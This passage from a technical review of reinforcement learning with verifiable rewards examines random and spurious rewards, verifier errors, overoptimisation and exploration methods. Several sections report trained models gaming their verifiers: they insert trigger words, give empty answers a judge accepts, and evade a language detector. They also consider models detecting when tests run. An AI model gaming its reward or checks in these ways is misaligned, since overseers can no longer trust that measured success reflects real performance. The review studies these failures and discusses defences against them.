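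The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training on the same data.

These results show that the effect extends beyond Qwen's mathematics models, but they do not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues note that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. They also capped the distilled Llama's responses at 8,192 tokens, so its score could have risen just because it finished more answers within the limit.

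To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, each correct response keeps $1 - n_c/G$ after GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the correct responses together receive

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With coin flips, $f$ wrong responses earn the reward and $g$ correct ones miss it. From Chen and colleagues' definition, the total for the correct responses then falls by

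$$\Delta = \frac{n_c\,f + (G-n_c)\,g}{G}$$

which they call the damage. On average, half the wrong responses earn the reward and half the correct ones miss it. Substituting these values gives an expected damage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, exactly the signal that accurate rewards would have provided. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, the signal is 3 and the expected damage is also 3, so the average push towards correct answers is zero.

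Chen and colleagues point out that the expected damage shrinks as more responses become correct. This is true only once more than half are correct, and the signal then shrinks by the same amount. A group with 4 correct responses out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 12. They also show that, for a strong model, more of the damage occurs in groups where missed rewards outnumber undeserved ones. This affects how the damage is divided among groups but not the total, because each kind of mistake contributes half of the total on average.

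The calculation predicts steadier training for stronger models, since the variance of the damage is $n_c(G-n_c)/(4G)$, which is small when nearly every response is correct. But if all problems were equally hard, the standard deviation at 70% accuracy would be only 8% lower than at 50%. The calculation can explain smaller losses and fluctuations, but not why some models improved.

### Was the starting score too low?

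Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than other evaluations of the same models. A model that started with such a low score could appear to improve just by learning the test's format, and better prompts or sampling settings could have the same effect without training.

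Shao and colleagues' own experiments with prompts support this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another research project, and 68.8% with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, only 2 points above the filler text, while training with true rewards raised it to 78.5%. Formatting explains only part of these differences, because another prompt produced more answers that the checker could read but scored only 61.6%.

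This comparison somewhat favors the filler text, which was the best of five prompts, since a trained model might also do better with a different prompt. Still, the model reached similar accuracy after training with each of three of the prompts, so a better starting prompt mostly reduced the gain from training.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The template lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and the apparent gains from training largely restored the accuracy it had without the template.

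### Can random rewards help on new problems?

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They used two of the checkpoints that OLMo-2-7B's developers published from throughout its original training. One came from the end of the main phase, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to higher-quality, more task-focused text.

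Each checkpoint produced a set of responses, and both then trained on each set with the same random rewards. Mao and colleagues repeated this 16 times:

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
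| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same reward errors, so Chen and colleagues' calculation cannot explain why the later one gained more. The difference in gains must come from the checkpoints themselves.

The best runs make the effect look larger than it usually was. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The gains in the last row were spread across more runs.

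Even these gains could come from drift, because a model at 13.5% has much further to rise than to fall. Suppose random updates shift its log-odds of success by 2, up or down with equal probability. It ends at either 53.6% or 2.1%, an average gain of 14 points without any push towards correct answers. A shift this large is plausible if success on many problems depends on one behaviour, such as showing the working. But the same shifts from 49.4% give almost no average gain, so drift cannot explain a consistent improvement like the one Shao and colleagues report.

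Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that a shared habit was important. They replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Prompts without mathematics can't have taught the model any, so training probably helped it use skills it already had.

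### Escape, or answers the model already had?

If random rewards had freed Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a local optimum, training on true rewards from the same starting point should have got stuck there. Instead, true rewards led to a larger gain. There is also no sign of a barrier between prose and code. If the model writes code with probability $s$, its expected accuracy is roughly

$$(1-s)\cdot 28.0\% + s\cdot 60.9\%$$

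which rises all the way as $s$ increases. The two accuracies come from different problems, but the Python prompt confirmed that more code raised the score. The one-line arithmetic model is in the opposite position, because its first steps towards a better method lower its reward.

Random rewards might still have taught the model to solve problems it previously couldn't, and pass@k can test for this. If the untrained model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of 16 responses will be correct 99.7% of the time. Raising its success rate to 90% would make it more likely to give an answer it could already produce. This raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k roughly unchanged when $k$ is large, or lowers it if the model loses alternative methods. New abilities would raise pass@k even for large $k$.

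The existing evidence suggests that random rewards strengthened abilities the models already had. On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the best of its 16 attempts from before training when it was trained with accurate rewards, but not when it was trained with random ones. On MATH-500, its responses also overlapped more with its original responses after training on random rewards than after training on true rewards. *Mirage or Method?* similarly identifies pass@k before training as a key factor in whether such surprising results appear.

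Shao and colleagues reported only pass@1 on MATH-500. A better test would measure pass@k for $k$ up to several hundred, before and after training on random rewards, using the same good prompt and problems newer than the model. If pass@k rose even at the largest $k$, the model would have gained new abilities, but it might have done so without crossing a barrier.

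## When does the model learn the error instead of averaging it out?

The model learns a reward error along with the task when the error is persistent, because the error then pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Updates from coin-flip rewards cancel out on average.

### How much of the gain is real?

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that, across the responses a starting policy $\pi_0$ produces, the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The error is persistent, so a response gets the same score, $V + X$, every time. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy under the measured reward is

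$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\; e^{V(y)/\beta}\; e^{X(y)/\beta}$$

Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the two exponential factors act separately. Multiplying a Gaussian density with variance $\tau^2$ by $e^{v/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $\tau^2/\beta$ and leaves its variance alone. The true reward therefore rises by $\tau^2/\beta$ and the error by $\sigma^2/\beta$, so the real share of the measured gain is

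$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the measured reward rises by 2.5 and the true reward by 2. If $\sigma$ is 2, the measured reward rises by 10, but the true reward still rises by only 2. The policy also moves much further from its starting point, to a KL divergence of $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(2\beta^2)$, or 10 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural), and 8 of those nats come from raising the error. With an error-free reward, the same divergence would have raised the true reward by about 4.5.

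If the errors were fresh noise with the same standard deviation of 2, the best policy would gain 2 in both true and measured reward, with none of the measured gain coming from error.

The calculation overstates how much error a real policy can learn, because it assumes that training scores every possible response and adjusts each one separately. A language model samples only a few responses to each problem. It mostly learns errors that many responses share, so $\sigma^2$ should include only the shared part of the error.

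Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same share for the expected true reward at a given measured reward. They note that independent Gaussian errors make optimization less efficient but not harmful, because the expected true reward still rises with the measured reward. That guarantee no longer applies if the errors have heavier tails or depend on the quality of the response.

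### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. For any heavy-tailed measured reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

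The construction shifts a tiny amount of probability onto responses with very high scores. Suppose a response's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the original model. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses raises the average measured reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.02 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 from error alone would require 50 nats.

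The true reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before in at least 99.9% of its responses. Kwa and colleagues proved that a light-tailed true reward can end up no higher than it started while the measured reward grows without limit. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, as in the Gaussian case.

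The theorem proves only that these policies exist, and training might not find them. A bounded reward rules them out, so they aren't a concern for ordinary RLVR, which gives scores of 0 and 1. They matter more for learned reward models and for quantities such as trading profit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched deliberately for high-scoring text, but producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

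### Why the true reward can fall

In practice, the true reward often rises and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against those. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

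$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Larger reward models and more training data made the loss smaller. In these runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy went without improving the true reward at any given distance.

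Independent Gaussian errors would not produce such a fall, and neither would the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the size of the error depends on the quality of the response, and they give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. True quality follows a standard Gaussian. The verifier scores responses with true quality between −1 and 1 with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and scores all others exactly. The average true quality is about 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but about 0.34 among those that score above 3, because nearly all of the latter are mediocre responses with large positive errors. With even stricter selection, the average slowly rises towards 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0) but never exceeds 1, although much better responses exist.

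Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when its reward comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. For independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation $\tau$, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

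$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is one in a thousand and $M$ is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so moving further than 6.4 nats cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful distance to 8.7 nats and raise the ceiling by only 17%.

The same bound holds when annotators sometimes choose the worse response at random. These mistakes stay in the data, but fitting the reward model can average them out. In the proof, a response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and with enough comparisons a few random mistakes hardly affect that share. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, the square-root law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and also held with noisy preferences.

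### Random and systematic errors side by side

Egashira and colleagues compared different verifier errors on one task, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. They generated new problems throughout training, so the model could not memorise answers, and they tracked accuracy with a perfect verifier that played no part in the reward. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of problems on the first attempt and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. After up to 500 steps, the figures were:

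| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
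| Accepts anything containing a programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. The systematic false positives did much more damage. Accepting near misses made training plateau because the verifier soon accepted almost every response. Rewards within nearly all groups became uniform, so training no longer pushed the policy to become more precise.

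The two single-word errors had very different effects because the model tended to write different things after each word. With the polite word, it opened politely and then usually worked through the problem correctly. With the programming term, it wrote something resembling code, followed by an invented output. After training with the programming-term error, the Qwen model solved 4.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

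To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of the responses that contain each one before training. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage, and it is negative when those responses are worse than usual. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Share of responses with the trigger at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
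|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The second trigger did almost no harm, even though the verifier accepted every response that contained it. This is probably because correct responses also earn the reward, and a common kind of rewarded response gains probability faster than a rare one. Once nearly every response is correct, responses with the trigger no longer have an advantage. A slightly more common trigger can spread before correct responses do, and then the policy stops learning to solve the problem.

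The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues halved the band of accepted near misses by having the verifier accept errors on only one side of the true value, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. With a one-sided band, the model learns to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm than systematic false positives, even in an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A policy can escape false negatives by avoiding whatever triggers them, whereas false positives reward it for continuing the behavior that triggers them.

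### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key do the most harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for its own common wrong answers worked almost as well as rewarding correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and found that 16.4% were actually correct. Once they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems.

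The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key, because the model already tended to give those answers. Policy entropy averaged 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for its existing mistakes and explores less. The model trained on the wrong key still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but with several attempts per problem its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower. When random answers replaced the correct ones, first-attempt accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

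Under the theory of random flips, the model should unlearn in both cases, since correct responses never earn a reward and wrong ones sometimes do. The model's own wrong answers probably did less damage because the responses that led to them were often well formatted and partly sound. Rewarding the model just for putting something in the answer box worked about as well.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They found errors in 372 of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. A method designed to correct for random flips did not reliably recover the lost accuracy, because it assumes that every problem has the same error rates.

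In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about a similar kind of error. For some training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as they did with all answers correct. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph problems, deteriorated when 50% or more were wrong.

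The two papers' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers, which could easily count as "nearly as well", and both papers found that damage grows with the error rate. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answers was wrong, so it was probably memorising the answer key. Llama also gave more varied responses than Qwen, but its reasoning often failed to support its answers, so variety alone didn't protect it from the errors.

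Rahman and colleagues made a Llama model more robust by changing its earlier training. After further training on mathematical text and then supervised training on worked reasoning, the model could improve even with 70% of the answers wrong. Supervised training on final solutions alone helped much less.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some persistent false positives seem nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on the same programming problems with about three tests per problem and with about 105. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

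The wrongly accepted programs shared little that a policy could learn. On the problem where wrong programs passed most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When correct and wrong programs in a group both passed, GRPO gave them equal advantages, so the update did not favour the wrong ones over the correct ones. In about 12% of groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, and the update did favour wrong code. Even so, the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in two other models.

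The result is reassuring only for small models and short runs. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved the main model's results on new problems by about 2 points. A loss of 0.75 points, which the study cannot rule out, would be about a third of that improvement. A stronger model might also learn a shortcut that works across many tests, such as detecting when a test is running.

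### Structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi found the same contrast across the 58 studies they surveyed. They conclude that an error's structure determines the kind of outcome, while its rate mainly determines how severe it is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger, including wrong answer keys and most leaky tests, cause gradual or limited damage.

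This explains much of the apparent conflict between papers that call an imperfect verifier good enough and papers that call noisy data destructive, since they studied different errors. It is also why choosing a verifier by its accuracy is risky. In one comparison the survey describes, a fine-tuned language model judged more accurately than a set of fixed rules, but the model being trained learned to fool it. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's persistent errors can even speed up early learning, before the model being trained learns to exploit them with longer training.

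The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model and most use mathematics, and several important results come from a single run. The survey also includes no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random flips. Whether the policy can trigger an error is therefore easier to determine after training than before.

### Better exploration also finds exploits

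Noise that helps a policy find better methods can also help it find exploitable errors in the reward, which are often easier to find. For the arithmetic model, writing out the steps increases reward only after practice, whereas a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets a reward of 1 immediately. If noise makes the model try both equally often, the gradient makes the useful method less likely and the exploit more likely.

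Cooling the noise slowly would make this worse. The annealing theorems guarantee the best solution under the measured reward. A policy that always exploits the verifier's errors earns the same maximum reward as one that answers every problem correctly, so the theorems do not imply that training will find the correct one. If far more parameter settings produce the exploit than produce correct answers, which is plausible when the exploit is as simple as a fixed phrase, a process with Langevin noise will spend more time on the exploit.

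Chance has a large effect on which runs go wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who trained a model on mathematics problems with a language model as a pass-or-fail judge. Ten runs differed only in their random seeds, but five collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that the judge accepted, and were stuck within about 170 steps. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the programming-term error did not affect an instruction-tuned Qwen model because the model never produced the term.

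Suppose runs find an exploit at a constant rate, and half have found it by the end of training. Doubling the rate would raise that share to 75%, and halving it would lower the share to 29%. The rate is less regular in real training, but any added randomness that makes unusual responses more common should raise the risk. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding reward noise to training with an exploitable judge and counting how many runs collapse. The fresh noise that Wei and colleagues used may be too weak to make much difference in either direction.

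Once a policy has adopted an exploit, noise is unlikely to make the policy abandon it. Every response earns the maximum reward, so the rewards within each group are equal and the gradient is zero without added noise. Added noise would make the policy drift, but any drift towards honest, imperfect answers lowers the measured reward, and the gradient then pushes the policy back towards the exploit.

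### Can randomness blur a persistent error?

Making the verifier's error occur at random did protect the model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the programming-term experiment with a verifier that accepted only some of the wrong responses containing the term. When it accepted 80% of them, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run headed towards collapse at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was close to normal.

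Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But Egashira and colleagues define that quantity using the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. A better explanation comes from comparing responses that all contain the trigger. If the verifier accepts the wrong ones with probability $p$, they earn $p$ on average while the correct ones earn 1, so a share $1-p$ of the reward signal survives:

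| Chance of accepting a wrong response with the trigger | Signal left among responses with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

If the trigger is rewarded 100% of the time, a policy that always uses it gets no extra reward for correct answers. At 80%, correct answers still add some reward, which fits Qwen's late recovery. The lower reward also makes a model less likely to start using the trigger. A model that solves 20% of problems without the trigger can gain from one that earns a reward of 0.5, but a model that solves 60% cannot.

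Most reward noise doesn't protect the policy from learning an exploit. With zero-mean noise, the exploit still receives the same average reward as a correct answer. Randomly flipping 20% of all rewards also keeps the two equal, lowering both averages to 0.8 and raising the average for wrong answers that don't use the exploit to 0.2. This slows learning but gives the model no reason to prefer the correct answer. To protect the policy, the randomness must lower the reward for the exploit specifically, which requires a source of information that doesn't share the error.

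A second verifier can supply that information. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger and also learned to answer correctly, since a correct response with the trigger satisfied both verifiers.

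Choosing at random among several imperfect verifiers would work similarly. If a trigger fools one verifier in four, its average reward is 0.25. The benefit comes from the differences between the verifiers rather than the random choice, since averaging all four scores would give the same expected reward with less noise. Choosing one at random just takes less compute. Either approach fails if the verifiers make the same mistakes. The survey cites an estimate that nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

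Repairing the judge is more direct. Li, Wu and Liu searched for responses that fooled their judge and trained it to reject them. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found triggers that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. If those acceptances are spread unpredictably across problems, such a trigger would receive an average reward of at most 0.31, which is less than a model gets from correct answers once it can solve a third of its problems.

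## Does randomness work better outside the reward?

Reward noise is added after the model has written its responses, so it can only change which of them the update reinforces. Randomness in the choice of tokens or in the model's weights acts earlier and can produce responses that the model would otherwise rarely write. Entropy bonuses and novelty bonuses change the objective so that the model keeps trying alternatives, but they add no randomness themselves.

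| Method | What it changes | Consistent through a response? | As the policy becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | The score | Yes, but only after the model has written it | Fades towards zero |
| Higher sampling temperature | The choice of each token | No, every token is a separate draw | Fades, but more slowly |
| Entropy bonus | The objective | No random draw | Grows relative to the reward |
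| Noise in the weights | The model that writes the response | Yes, if the weights stay fixed meanwhile | Keeps its size, but has larger gaps between tokens to overcome |
| Novelty bonus | The reward, by a rule | No random draw | Has no effect if all responses are alike |

### Choosing tokens more randomly

The sampling temperature $\tau$ divides every token's logit before softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 at $\tau = 1$. Raising $\tau$ to 1.2 increases the unlikely token's probability to about 0.003, so over 1,000 such choices, the model would pick it about three times on average instead of once.

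These departures are independent of each other, so one may start a promising approach and the next may disrupt it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7 and found that results got worse above 1.5.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, proposed Exploratory Annealed Decoding, which starts each response hot and cools it as the model writes. The temperature for token $t$ is

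$$\tau_t = \max\{\,1+\tau_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; \tau_{\min}\}$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is usually 1.2 and $d$ controls the rate of cooling. The reasoning is that early tokens determine the approach and later ones fill in the details. In one of their tests, branching into several continuations early in a response led to better majority-vote answers than branching late.

At the start of training, $d$ is 25, so the temperature falls below 1 after five tokens and, for the smaller models, reaches its minimum of 0.1 after 19. Each training step adds 5 to $d$ to allow for longer responses. After 1,000 steps, the temperature stays above 1 for about 900 tokens. The method therefore lowers the temperature within each response but allows more randomness as training goes on, whereas simulated annealing lowers the temperature over the whole run.

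Yang and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their method had a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, although the lead shrank over time and with 16 responses per problem. Changing the temperature also means that the responses no longer come from the policy that training updates. The usual correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies a token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the sampling policy, with the ratio capped. Yang and colleagues needed this correction for stable gains in the score of the worst of 16 responses.

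Entropy did not fall steadily in these runs, and Yang and colleagues interpret this as a gradual move out of a local optimum. But the same cooling schedule also improved majority-vote accuracy in most tests on models they had not trained, so at least part of the benefit comes from better samples rather than from escaping a local optimum.

### Paying the policy to stay uncertain

An entropy bonus adds $\beta H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H$ is the policy entropy and $\beta$ sets the strength. With two responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, let $p$ be the probability of the better one. The gradient with respect to its log-odds is

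$$p(1-p)\Big(\Delta - \beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Both parts shrink near certainty, but the bonus shrinks more slowly because of the logarithm. The policy settles where the log-odds equal $\Delta/\beta$. If $\Delta = 1$, the better response gets more than 99.99% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 88% at $\beta = 0.5$. A strong bonus therefore lowers accuracy unless the designer later reduces it, an approach supported by the theory of entropy annealing. In *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025), doubling the weight of an entropy-based bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 clearly lowered one method's performance.

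The best evidence that entropy can remove a barrier comes from a very small problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) studied an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the poorer reward. With a bonus that faded during training, none did. Because the gradients were computed exactly, less gradient noise cannot explain the improvement.

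The researchers then measured the reward along a straight line between a poor solution and a good one, and found a valley between them. When they made the policies more random and added the bonus, a smooth path replaced the valley. A likely reason is that a nearly deterministic agent almost never reaches the other corner, so small changes in its preferences don't increase its reward. A more random agent sometimes reaches both corners, so any shift towards the better one increases its reward immediately.

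Another path might go around the valley, so the valley does not prove that a barrier surrounded the poor solution. The poor solution was also in a very flat region, so a plateau may have caused part of the difficulty. The effect also depended on the task. With two simulated walking robots, more random policies reached final rewards two to eight times as high as the least random ones. With a third, HalfCheetah, all policies reached similar final rewards and the landscape hardly changed.

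In language models, Jia and colleagues found that an entropy bonus raised entropy without raising the level at which accuracy stalled. Petrenko and colleagues point out two practical problems. A fixed $\beta$ cannot adapt as training changes the policy, and computing the exact bonus takes a lot of memory. One of their alternatives, REPO, changes each token's advantage to

$$A - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\log\pi]\big)$$

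which favours unlikely tokens. The program doubles the strength of this term when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. A second method, ADAPO, instead adjusts how far an update may raise a token's probability before clipping takes effect.

Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified, whereas entropy fell by nearly 90% under ordinary GRPO. The difference also affected later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with REPO kept exploring.

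The best AppWorld result came from a plain policy gradient method with no entropy control, which solved 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the challenging ones. It made one update per batch and used a more precise number format, so some of the collapse that entropy control repairs may come from reusing old responses and from imprecise arithmetic.

### Writing with slightly altered weights

*Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) put noise in a network's weights and trained the strength of that noise along with the other parameters. Bai and colleagues brought weight noise to RLVR. In each round, they create a copy of the model with parameters

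$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The copy generates the responses, and GRPO then updates the original model. The copy's weights stay fixed during generation, so a tendency, such as to use algebra rather than guess, lasts through the whole response.

The method needs truncated importance sampling to correct for the difference between the two models. The correction raised average pass@256 from 74.3% to 76.9%. Without it, the method did no better than ordinary GRPO, which scored 74.7% in another of the paper's comparisons.

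The correction also limits what weight noise can do. Suppose a useful token has probability 0.001 under the original model and 0.1 under the copy. It appears 100 times as often, but each appearance counts for only a hundredth as much. The average update stays roughly the same, but it no longer depends on a single lucky sample. Weight noise of this kind can therefore help a policy learn from rare successes, but it won't redirect an average gradient that points away from a better method.

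With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages over five mathematics tests were:

| Training | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| With fixed weight noise | 43.6% | 50.0% | 77.1% |
| With adaptive weight noise | 44.1% | 50.6% | 79.5% |

In the adaptive version, the original model first writes two trial responses to each problem. The program increases the noise if the responses are more alike and the model is more confident than usual, and reduces it otherwise. Reward noise, by contrast, fades as the policy narrows. The adaptive noise can vary by only 20% from its starting strength, so its 2.4-point gain over fixed noise is surprisingly large and may be partly luck.

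The benefits were smaller with Qwen3-4B. Average pass@256 rose from 72.0% to 72.5%, while pass@1 fell from 33.8% to 31.9%.

Bai and colleagues also compared weight noise with raising the training temperature to the best value they found. On the 2024 AIME, pass@256 was 81.6% with weight noise and 72.7% with the higher temperature. They attribute the gap to long responses, in which independent changes to tokens accumulate into incoherence. The evidence for this is weak, because the test has only 30 problems and another of their comparisons lists 74.6% for the same strength of weight noise. On the other three tests, the lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points and did not grow steadily with response length.

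Weight noise also led to correct answers on some problems that the untrained model had failed 300 times in a row. This suggests that the model learned new ways to solve problems, but the untrained model may already have had a small chance of solving these. With a 0.2% chance per attempt, it would fail 300 times in a row more than half the time.

### Rounding errors as exploration

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which rounds it slightly. *QeRL* (2025) used 4-bit weights to make training more efficient and found that the rounding errors raised policy entropy. These errors never change, so *QeRL* also added random noise to the model's normalisation layers and reduced the noise exponentially during training, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.0005.

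The paper's text describes new noise for every forward pass, but its algorithm draws noise once per training step. A model generally makes one forward pass for each token it writes, so new noise on every pass would change the model's preferences from token to token, while noise drawn once per step would keep them consistent through a response.

After training with GRPO, accuracy on GSM8K was as follows. Except in the last row, the researchers trained only LoRA's added weights:

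| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| 4-bit, NF4 format | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 format | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 format | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with fading noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
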